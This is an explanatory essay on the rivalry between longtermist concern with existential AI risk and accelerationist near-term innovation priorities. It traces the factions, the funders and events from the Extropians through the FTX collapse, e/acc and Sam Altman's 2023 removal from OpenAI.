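# Distant-future risk and near-term innovation as rival priorities in the technology industry

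## What are the two priorities, and who holds them?

Since about 2000, people who build, fund and regulate technology have disagreed about what should come first. Some founders, donors and politicians prioritize risks that could end humanity or permanently damage its long-run future. Others prioritize rapid innovation that brings new products, economic growth and national strength over the next few years. The disagreement extends to weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology, but it has come to center on artificial intelligence, especially since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

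### The terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) contrasts this view with familiar calls to plan decades or perhaps a century ahead on climate change or poverty. Longtermists take seriously the effects of present choices thousands or even millions of years from now. A government that accepted longtermism might stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic worse than any on record, largely for the sake of people who would otherwise never be born.

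Strong longtermism is the more demanding view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state this more exactly as two claims about the most important choices people face today. The first is that every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which they take to begin, say, 100 years after the decision. The second is that every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Both claims are about the good one could expect given the information available at the time, not the good that actually results.

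Greaves and MacAskill's main test case is a society deciding how to spend its money. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and they treat that as a rough ceiling on the good that money can do in the near term. A strong longtermist would still move the next $100 from bednets to preventing human extinction if the expected benefit to later generations were many times larger. Most of the argument depends on that condition. Someone who holds only the weaker view can fund both causes without ranking them.

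An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom classified disasters by how many people they would affect and whether those people could recover. Only a global disaster with no possible recovery counts as existential. Bostrom excluded a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, and he classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as horrible but "endurable". An official who ranked dangers this way would negotiate over the American and Russian arsenals first, even if smaller arsenals were more likely to be used.

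"Risk" in this sense depends on what people know when they decide. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that testing it might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule out that outcome beforehand.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes how it spread in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, with malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare among its causes. A donor persuaded by EA might give to a bednet charity abroad instead of a local museum because evidence suggests the money would save more lives. Only part of the movement is longtermist, and an effective altruist can spend a lifetime working on malaria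 without taking a view on the distant future.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022, and its name plays on effective altruism. Its supporters want technology, above all AI, to be developed as fast as possible. A legislator who shared this view would vote against a bill requiring companies to get a licence before training a powerful model.

Near-term innovation priorities put products, growth, investment and national competitiveness over the next few years ahead of precaution against catastrophe. A company with these priorities would release a new model this month instead of delaying it for another round of safety tests. The priorities have no founding text, and managers can hold them without having heard of e/acc, perhaps only because a rival has set a launch date.

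### Three questions that public debate merges

Arguments about AI tend to mix three questions. The factual question is whether and when a catastrophe would come. The moral question is whose interests count, and in particular how much weight to give people not yet born. The policy question is how fast to build. Answering one doesn't settle the others, though people often assume it does. Someone can worry about extinction without caring about the distant future, and can care about the distant future without wanting to slow down.

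Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within five years can reject longtermism entirely and still demand that AI companies stop, because the people now alive are reason enough. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has expressed a similar fear, telling NPR that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity (Kaste, 2025).

Some advocates of faster innovation also appeal to the far future. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted in July 2022 by beff, a pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, is an early statement of accelerationist doctrine. It argues that most of the energy life could use lies outside the solar system, and that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms "in order to spread to the stars". It opposes regulation partly on the grounds that regulation suppresses the variety a civilisation needs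 in order to adapt, and that over a long enough period an adaptive system outperforms a static one. The physics behind this is much more speculative than the economics. The time horizon is as long as any longtermist's, but the paper concludes that technological progress should speed up. The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a related conclusion without the cosmology, arguing that economic growth is a top moral priority because it will make future generations wealthier.

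Other accelerationists argue mainly that AI could save lives. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) wrote, "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen and beff both favor speed, but for quite different reasons, so refuting one argument would not refute the other.

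The career of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist and now among the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, shows how much a person's position can depend on the factual question alone. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes him saying around 1998 that humanity should reach the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, as fast as possible, because people were suffering and it would solve their problems. In 2001 he began working on how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. His view on speed then reversed. Justen attributes the change to growing worry about safety, which is enough to explain it, since a person who wants to rescue humanity will turn against a technology once he thinks it will kill everybody.

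### Why "distant-future risk" is a contested label

In 2023 it was common to describe AI catastrophe as a remote possibility. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) contrasted people concerned about "far-future risks that sound like science fiction" with people alarmed by the practical problems that chatbots and deepfakes were already causing. Many of those warning of catastrophe would reject that description. Justen finds that the main wings of the AI safety movement, despite their disagreements, agree that powerful AI will probably arrive within a decade and that it could end badly.

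Part of the confusion is that "distant" can refer to the date of the disaster or to the dates of the lives that would be lost. Under the 100-year threshold that Greaves and MacAskill suggest, a catastrophe in 2035 would be a near-future event. It would matter so much to a longtermist because of everything after 2126 that would then never happen. "Distant" therefore describes a longtermist's reason for caring about AI risk much better than it describes the predicted date. Greaves and MacAskill also remark that when a pundit takes a "long-term" view, it means the next five or ten years, and the 2035 catastrophe would count as long-term in that sense.

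Calling a danger "distant" makes it sound as if it can wait, but dropping the word does not show that the danger is close. Some critics think even the phrase "distant-future risk" gives the risk too much credence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose work Justen summarises, regard AI as a transformative but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They reject the idea of an impending superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The science writer Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treating the extinction story as something the AI industry has imposed on the public.

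### Five parties

The debate over these two priorities has more than two sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. A useful description of the debate in the United States needs at least five groups, and even then some of the largest companies don't fit neatly into any of them. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide from the news agency AFP, places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle of companies that speak about safety while continuing to build, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have long worked to keep regulation to a minimum.

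The popular names for the camps are biased. Opponents call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers", and accelerationists call anyone who wants to slow down a "decel", short for decelerationist. News outlets now use "doomer" as a neutral description, which hides how much the people it describes disagree about the likelihood of doom.

Longtermists and AI safety advocates, two overlapping groups, want precaution against catastrophe. Justen, whose employer receives money from one of the organisations involved, identifies two older networks. One formed around Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong, and the other around effective altruism and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In the months after ChatGPT's release, eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the cause,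 and as the coalition grew, its concerns widened to include job loss and the concentration of power. The networks disagree sharply over Anthropic, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models). Many around Yudkowsky consider it hypocritical for building what it warns against. Many around Coefficient Giving hope that a careful company at the frontier can do the necessary safety research and put pressure on its rivals to behave better.

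Accelerationists want AI built quickly and with little or no regulation. The best-known are investors and executives: Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. They accuse safety advocates of serving large companies that want regulation to crush smaller competitors. eNCA observes that accelerationists also make their fortunes from the technology's success, which is a reason to examine their claims closely but doesn't prove them wrong. According to Justen, fewer people call themselves e/acc than in 2024 because the technology figures around President Trump have absorbed much of the movement's spirit.

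Critics who put present harms first focus on problems such as discrimination, job loss, surveillance and strain on power grids. The group took shape in the mid-2010s, when researchers found racial bias in facial recognition and in software used in criminal sentencing. Timnit Gebru, whom Google controversially fired in 2020, is a leading figure, along with Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini. Like safety advocates, they distrust unregulated AI, but they object to how much attention speculative dangers receive. Justen notes that these critics, now part of a broader left-leaning coalition, tend to dislike AI products more than do the people who think AI may end the world, many of whom like new technology and happily ride in driverless taxis.

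Politicians focused on competition with China judge AI policy by its effect on national power. Scribner reports that the Trump administration argues the safety outlook associated with effective altruism would put the United States at risk of falling behind. But Justen shows that people use the goal of beating China to justify opposite policies. Safety advocates say that regulation builds public trust, which speeds adoption, while their opponents say that companies will win if the government leaves them alone. Some want to deny China advanced chips, while others want to sell chips freely so that the world comes to depend on American technology. Justen does not count China hawks as a distinct camp for this reason. They still belong in this account because an appeal to rivalry can persuade a politician who has no interest in either extinction or cosmic destiny.

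Voters angry about local effects are the least organised of the five. eNCA mentions them only in passing, noting that huge data centres face opposition across the United States. Someone can object to a nearby data centre without having an opinion on superintelligence or future generations, or wanting to slow AI down elsewhere. This discontent also crosses party lines. Justen finds distrust of large technology companies among Trump's supporters, along with worries about jobs, children's safety and religious values. In 2025, the right-wing populist Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both opposed a proposal to penalise states that regulated AI.

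## How did distant-future risk become a concern of technology leaders?

Many of the people who later warned about AI were enthusiasts for it in the 1990s. Some of them met on the email list of the Extropy Institute, whose members called themselves Extropians, a play on "entropy", because they hoped to resist decay and live indefinitely. They were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to take people beyond the limits of human biology. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the Observer, described them as optimistic libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, participants included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

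Max More, a leader of the group, recalled in the newsletter Roots of Progress that the group had no such wealth behind it, and that Silicon Valley's millions went to its offshoots only later. More went on to write a "Proactionary Principle" that argued against precaution. People on both sides of the later dispute therefore came from the same small circle. Unlike most scientists of the time, they assumed that machines would one day outthink people.

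### Joy's warning and Bostrom's answer

Scientists began warning about man-made extinction in the 1940s. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces that tradition from the founders of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to Carl Sagan's campaign over nuclear winter. Most of those scientists feared weapons that governments built. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, raised the same fear about technologies that companies hoped to sell. Markoff (2000) called him an "unlikely prophet" who had broken with a habitually optimistic industry.

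Joy dated his unease to a meeting with Kurzweil in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, including a passage that described people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy found on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning.

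In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from earlier weapons because their products can copy themselves, so one robot can become many. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would let small groups cause mass destruction. Because companies were developing these technologies for profit, few people had a reason to publicize the dangers.

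Joy rejected two possible solutions. He argued that colonising space would leave most people behind, and that the danger might follow the colonists. Defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanotechnology, would, he thought, be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He admitted that relinquishing commercial technologies would be harder to verify, since inspectors would need access to laboratories and computer networks that companies had good reasons to keep private.

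Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000), which called the developments inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Bostrom's answer, a 2002 paper on existential risk, proved more influential. It grew out of a talk to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, as he explained in the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and he thanked Joy for discussions. Beard and Torres date the academic field to that paper.

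Bostrom shared Joy's fear but thought that a ban would fail. If a technology has large commercial potential, he wrote, "it is probably impossible to prevent it from being developed". He thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, so he proposed differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For instance, researchers would work on vaccines before anyone perfected an engineered virus.

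Bostrom wanted to speed up the development of some technologies, including superintelligence. He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that if it arrived early it could help with other threats, above all nanotechnology. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of extinction and a badly programmed superintelligence only fourth. He also considered a permanent failure to develop advanced technology to be an existential disaster itself. Joy's argument would require engineers to give up certain research, but an engineer who accepted Bostrom's could decide to build superintelligence carefully and soon.

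### Two institutes and their patrons

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute took that name in 2013. Its original purpose was to create a superhuman AI, and it began designing a programming language to do so. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* recounts that it later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for researchers and futurists. The investor Peter Thiel became the institute's main patron. The New Atlantis reported that Thiel said on stage at the 2009 summit that once he learned about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

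The institute's income was small. Its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it received $500,000 to $700,000 a year, of which Thiel had given $250,000. The best-known organisation working on AI risk therefore got between a third and a half of its income from one investor.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, led by Bostrom, also began with one rich man's money. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it funded the institute. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes a seed grant that paid for a few people for three years. The staff worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement at first, then turned towards AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning began to advance quickly.

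Another early patron, Jaan Tallinn, had helped create the internet phone service Skype. In August 2011 he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that machines smarter than people might wipe out humanity, and that more people should think about this. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) describes the talk. The blogger wanted to say something intelligent to him but knew little about the subject. Tallinn later helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and, in 2014, the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

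Effective altruists came to the subject more slowly. Readers had repeatedly asked GiveWell whether to donate to the Singularity Institute, and GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) acknowledged that its writer knew the issue only from two blogs and conversations with the institute's president. In 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky publicly advised against donating. But GiveWell kept looking into the issue, and its later preliminary review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, called it plausible that machines would perform many or even all human cognitive tasks this century.

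By then GiveWell had partnered with Good Ventures, the far wealthier foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The partnership began in 2011 and became Open Philanthropy. According to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, Open Philanthropy has since given $15.9 million to the institute that Karnofsky once rejected, almost ten times as much as Thiel's foundation has given.

### Founders who feared their own product

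In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, was looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can. Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hassabis spent a year preparing to talk to Thiel about chess, and that Thiel and his firm then put about $2.25 million into the new company, DeepMind. Its three founders believed they were well placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* recounts a 2011 interview in which Legg, one of the founders, discussed those risks candidly.

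Elon Musk heard the warning from Hassabis about two years later, in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. According to *The control key* (2023), a magazine account of the meeting, Musk said nothing for almost a minute and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

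When Google and Facebook tried to buy DeepMind, its founders demanded a ban on military use of their technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million in 2014. The ethics board first met in August 2015, next to Musk's office. Musk no longer held a stake in DeepMind, because Google had bought out all the shareholders.

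Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, began as one chapter of a book about many kinds of catastrophe, and Ough describes how that chapter took over the project. *Superintelligence* brought academic work on AI risk to readers who could fund more of it. Musk and Bill Gates praised the book in public, and Sam Altman, the new head of Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the topic.

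In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers, philosophers and founders, including Musk, Hassabis and Bostrom, in Puerto Rico. The meeting produced an open letter that called for research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial, but not for a slowdown. Thousands of people signed it, and Musk then pledged $10 million for such research. Ough credits Musk with the first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

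That July, at Musk's birthday party, he quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page expected that people would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page accused him of favouring humans over digital life. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk took his next step because he thought Page was dangerously wrong and because he was angry about losing DeepMind.

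Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, and Peter Thiel was among the backers who together pledged $1 billion. The founders said they would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, mainly to gain influence over how the lab handled safety, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board.

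Late in 2017 Musk tried to take control of OpenAI and combine it with his car company, Tesla. He left when the other founders resisted, and the lab urgently needed new money. Altman set up a for-profit company under the non-profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Dario Amodei, a senior researcher with ties to effective altruism, disliked the commercial turn. He and some colleagues asked the board to remove Altman and left after they failed to persuade it. In 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic, intending to build AI under much tighter controls. Tallinn led its first large funding round.

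Safety work had meanwhile become useful to the business. Ough notes that two former Oxford researchers, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and now underlies every major language model. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, lists this method among several safety projects that later brought the company commercial success. Many of the staff who worked on those projects felt Altman had turned their work against its purpose.

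### The peak, 2022 to 2023

Hao reports that funding for AI safety research from sources linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half of that over the previous seven years. The new donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He credited the philosopher William MacAskill with persuading him over lunch to get rich so he could give the money away.

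Bankman-Fried announced the FTX Future Fund in early 2022 and planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion by the end of the year. By the end of June the fund had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, for work that included AI safety, pandemic prevention and the growth of effective altruism. Bankman-Fried separately put about $500 million of FTX money into Anthropic. By Ough's account, half the staff at Oxford's institute and its neighbours seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas that summer to help plan the giving. The giving ended when FTX collapsed in November.

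MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published that August, brought longtermism to a general audience. Musk told his followers that the book was "a close match for my philosophy". He had already shared a 2003 paper by Bostrom on the value of settling space, calling it "likely the most important paper ever written" (Crary, 2026, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*).

Progress in AI then influenced people whom philosophical arguments had not. Gates had praised *Superintelligence* but doubted that language models would ever reason well, and he told OpenAI's leaders that he would stay sceptical until one passed an advanced biology exam. In August 2022 they showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which showed the public what language models could do.

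In March 2023, a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted developers to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop voluntarily. They cited propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control of civilisation, so people could sign without believing in longtermism. The signers included Musk, Tallinn, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people eventually added their names, but no major laboratory paused.

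In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it, although none of them had signed the March letter. So did Gates, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The statement contained no specific legal proposal or deadline, which made it easy for people who disagreed on other issues to support it.

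### Bletchley and the move into government

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in the same month. In June he chose Ian Hogarth to lead a government taskforce with £100 million to spend on AI safety. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently warned of a race towards "God-like AI". Within six months of the March letter, a major government was providing funding and staff to work on ideas that had circulated among a few charities and laboratories.

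Sunak then invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The United States, where President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit, announced its own institute.

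The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued in a London speech that a person who loses health care because of a faulty algorithm faces an existential threat too. The governments that signed had therefore accepted catastrophe as a legitimate subject for policy, but they had not agreed that it should come first or committed themselves to longtermism.

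### Did the ideas persuade founders, or suit them?

Perhaps founders heard a good argument and changed their minds. Or perhaps they welcomed ideas that made their work look like the most important in history. Crary takes the suspicious view. She argues that longtermism lets AI companies present the race to build AGI as philanthropy and play down the damage they do along the way, and that the same billionaires who praise the theory pay for the institutes that produce it. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, is harsher still, claiming that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. (Torres, a former longtermist, later joined Timnit Gebru in a broader attack on transhumanism, longtermism and related beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL.)

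There is good evidence that some technology leaders were persuaded of the risk. Karnofsky examined the case for funding work on AI risk, publicly rejected the leading charity, and changed his mind over several years. DeepMind's founders turned down a higher offer so that they could keep their safety conditions. Hinton gave up his position at Google and had no start-up to promote. The capabilities of new models seem to have persuaded some people more than any philosopher did, which would explain why so many eminent scientists spoke up in the same few months of 2023.

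The story of Musk's conversion is weaker evidence than it looks. It depends on the two men's memories, and Metz and colleagues give a slightly different version, in which Hassabis warned that the machines might follow the colonists to Mars. Hassabis was also seeking investors, and his warning persuaded Musk to become one. Musk already saw his rockets as a way to save humanity, so he could accept the argument by adding another danger to his list, without changing his view of himself. Thiel's motives are even harder to judge. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history of DeepMind, he liked the company partly because backing AGI was a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he declined to invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

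The two public appeals of 2023 offer a rough test of whether the founders' concern about extinction was sincere. The leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk, which left their plans intact, but not the letter calling for a six-month pause. One would expect this if the idea of extinction risk suited them, but also if they sincerely feared extinction and thought that rivals would ignore a pause, so it counts against their sincerity without settling the question. Musk signed the letter, but he had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month, and a pause would have helped a newcomer catch up.

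Flattery doesn't easily explain why the founders adopted a view based on fear. A founder who only wanted to feel important could have adopted Page's vision of digital minds spreading beyond humanity, which made his work as world-historic as Musk's without raising embarrassing questions about why he was building something that might kill everyone. Crary's own history suggests that part of the appeal is better explained by the transhumanist ideas about superhuman machines that many of these people had absorbed before anyone asked them to worry. They did not need persuading that such machines were possible, the point at which most other listeners would have rejected the argument.

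Self-interest better explains what they did once they were worried. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, said the goal was to mitigate the downsides of AI and "not to eliminate them or pause their development". Thiel, Musk and Tallinn all paid for research into the danger and also invested in companies building the technology. Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous research attracted no comparable backer. Bostrom had made a serious argument for building carefully instead, and the founders may have been right to accept it, but its conclusion also let them keep their companies. Their belief that they were the right people to build AI is therefore less trustworthy than their fear of it.

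## Why did that concern lose ground between late 2022 and 2025?

The concern began to lose ground before its political influence peaked. The movement that funded much of the work on AI risk lost its most generous new donor a year before the Bletchley summit, but governments still took up its warnings. Investors, company boards and governments then came to favour faster AI development at different times, and the order of these shifts helps explain the decline.

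### What the collapse of FTX cost

Bankman-Fried had diverted FTX customers' deposits to his own trading firm, and when customers asked for their money back, the exchange could not pay. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The people running its Future Fund resigned together, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the fund had awarded $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The data site Our World in Data was not affected because its trustees had checked the donor and turned down $7.5 million.

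Open Philanthropy, by far the largest remaining funder, paused most new longtermist commitments that month. Its staff then set a new standard for grants by ranking nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months and working out how much they could spend each year if their capital had to last 20 to 50 years. About 40 percent of the money had gone to grants that would have met the new standard outright, and about 70 percent to grants that would have met it under certain conditions. FTX was only one cause of the tightening. Meta's share price had also fallen, which shrank Moskovitz's fortune, and more projects were competing for grants. Open Philanthropy still expected its longtermist spending to stay level or rise, so the field lost the rapid growth it had been promised but kept most of its existing income.

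Some groups also had to return money. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The charity's *EV updates* reports that a law firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. The charity also decided to split into independent organisations.

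The damage to the movement's reputation was harder to repair, because Bankman-Fried had always said that he went into finance to give money away. Critics asked whether a philosophy of maximising expected good had encouraged him to gamble with other people's savings. MacAskill, who had advised the fund, answered that a clear-thinking effective altruist should oppose the idea that the end justifies the means, and cited earlier writings to that effect. Kahn points out that those writings relied partly on a utilitarian calculation that the bad publicity would do more harm than the wrongdoing did good. That calculation would hardly restrain someone sure of not being caught. Moskovitz said that effective altruism had either encouraged the behaviour or provided a "convenient rationalization" for it, and that either was bad.

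New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise a share of their income to charity, fell about 70 percent from 2022 to 2023. In a later survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 41 percent of effective altruists surveyed agreed at least somewhat that their movement had a leadership vacuum.

### How a joke became an investors' cause

Effective accelerationism was six months old when FTX failed. Verdon announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. He admits the post was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He and another anonymous user, Bayeslord, discussed the idea in late-night audio chats that at first drew fewer than ten people.

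Both men described e/acc's origins in a conversation preserved in an informal transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They had given their beliefs a "joke label" and meant to troll effective altruists, but Bayeslord also seriously feared that people like Bankman-Fried were gaining the political influence to act on a 2019 paper by Bostrom. The paper argued that some future invention might let almost anyone devastate civilisation, and that preventing this could require intensive surveillance and much stronger global government. Bostrom acknowledged that such powers would themselves be dangerous, but Bayeslord read the paper as a recommendation. One strand of e/acc therefore began as a reaction to longtermism when longtermism had the most money.

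Andreessen joined that conversation and called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He complained that the economy had stagnated since the 1970s and that without growth, politics becomes a fight over who gets what. He said little about thermodynamics. By the end of 2023 he had added "e/acc" to his online profile and published his manifesto, where he listed Verdon among its "patron saints". Garry Tan and several software founders had also adopted the label, and The Free Press reported that the audio chats by then drew up to 10,000 listeners. After Forbes revealed Verdon's identity that December, Verdon announced $14.1 million in funding for his computing company, whose investors included Tan.

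E/acc had very little organisation behind it. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and hoped to find allies, told Dodds in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that he could find no e/acc conferences, meetings or foundations. The founders had named a feeling that many people in the industry already shared. The New Atlantis traces that feeling to the public backlash against technology companies after 2016, and adds that venture funding had crashed from its 2022 peak, leaving AI as the industry's main source of excitement. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* likewise says Andreessen formalised a position that had already gained ground among executives. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that the philosophy was a "balm" for researchers who earn enormous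 salaries by automating other people's jobs. Hendrycks is an opponent, but his explanation fits an industry in which belief in speed had begun to coincide with financial interest.

The founders were less reckless than their slogans suggested. Both repeatedly told followers that they supported research on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord preferred to call "reliability engineering", but they objected to slowing AI development out of fear.

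### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work, but it gave no examples. The directors who removed him were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures.

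Those connections were enough for many investors to blame effective altruism before anyone outside the board knew its reasons. In *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, Lichtenberg (2023) recorded their reactions over the first weekend. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and shared a message telling "doomer people" that they had wasted their one chance. Verdon accused effective altruists of infiltrating the company and advised founders, "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". David Sacks wanted to replace the directors with "founders and investors who have skin in the game" and turn the non-profit into an ordinary corporation.

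Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive openly supported Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman to lead a new AI department. Some 770 employees, nearly the whole staff, threatened to leave. An unnamed source told The Free Press that almost all of them shared the e/acc outlook. They also had a financial motive, because investors were preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. According to Good Morning America, Altman returned four days after his removal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

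Later evidence fits the investors' version poorly. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, examined more than 30,000 documents and attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust. By OpenAI's summary, the board had acted within its discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry, and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that the review also found the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. These findings call for caution because OpenAI never published the full review, and the directors who oversaw it had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. But a person familiar with the old board's thinking also told Dodds that existential risk played little part and that the directors mainly feared Altman was concentrating power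 and escaping their supervision.

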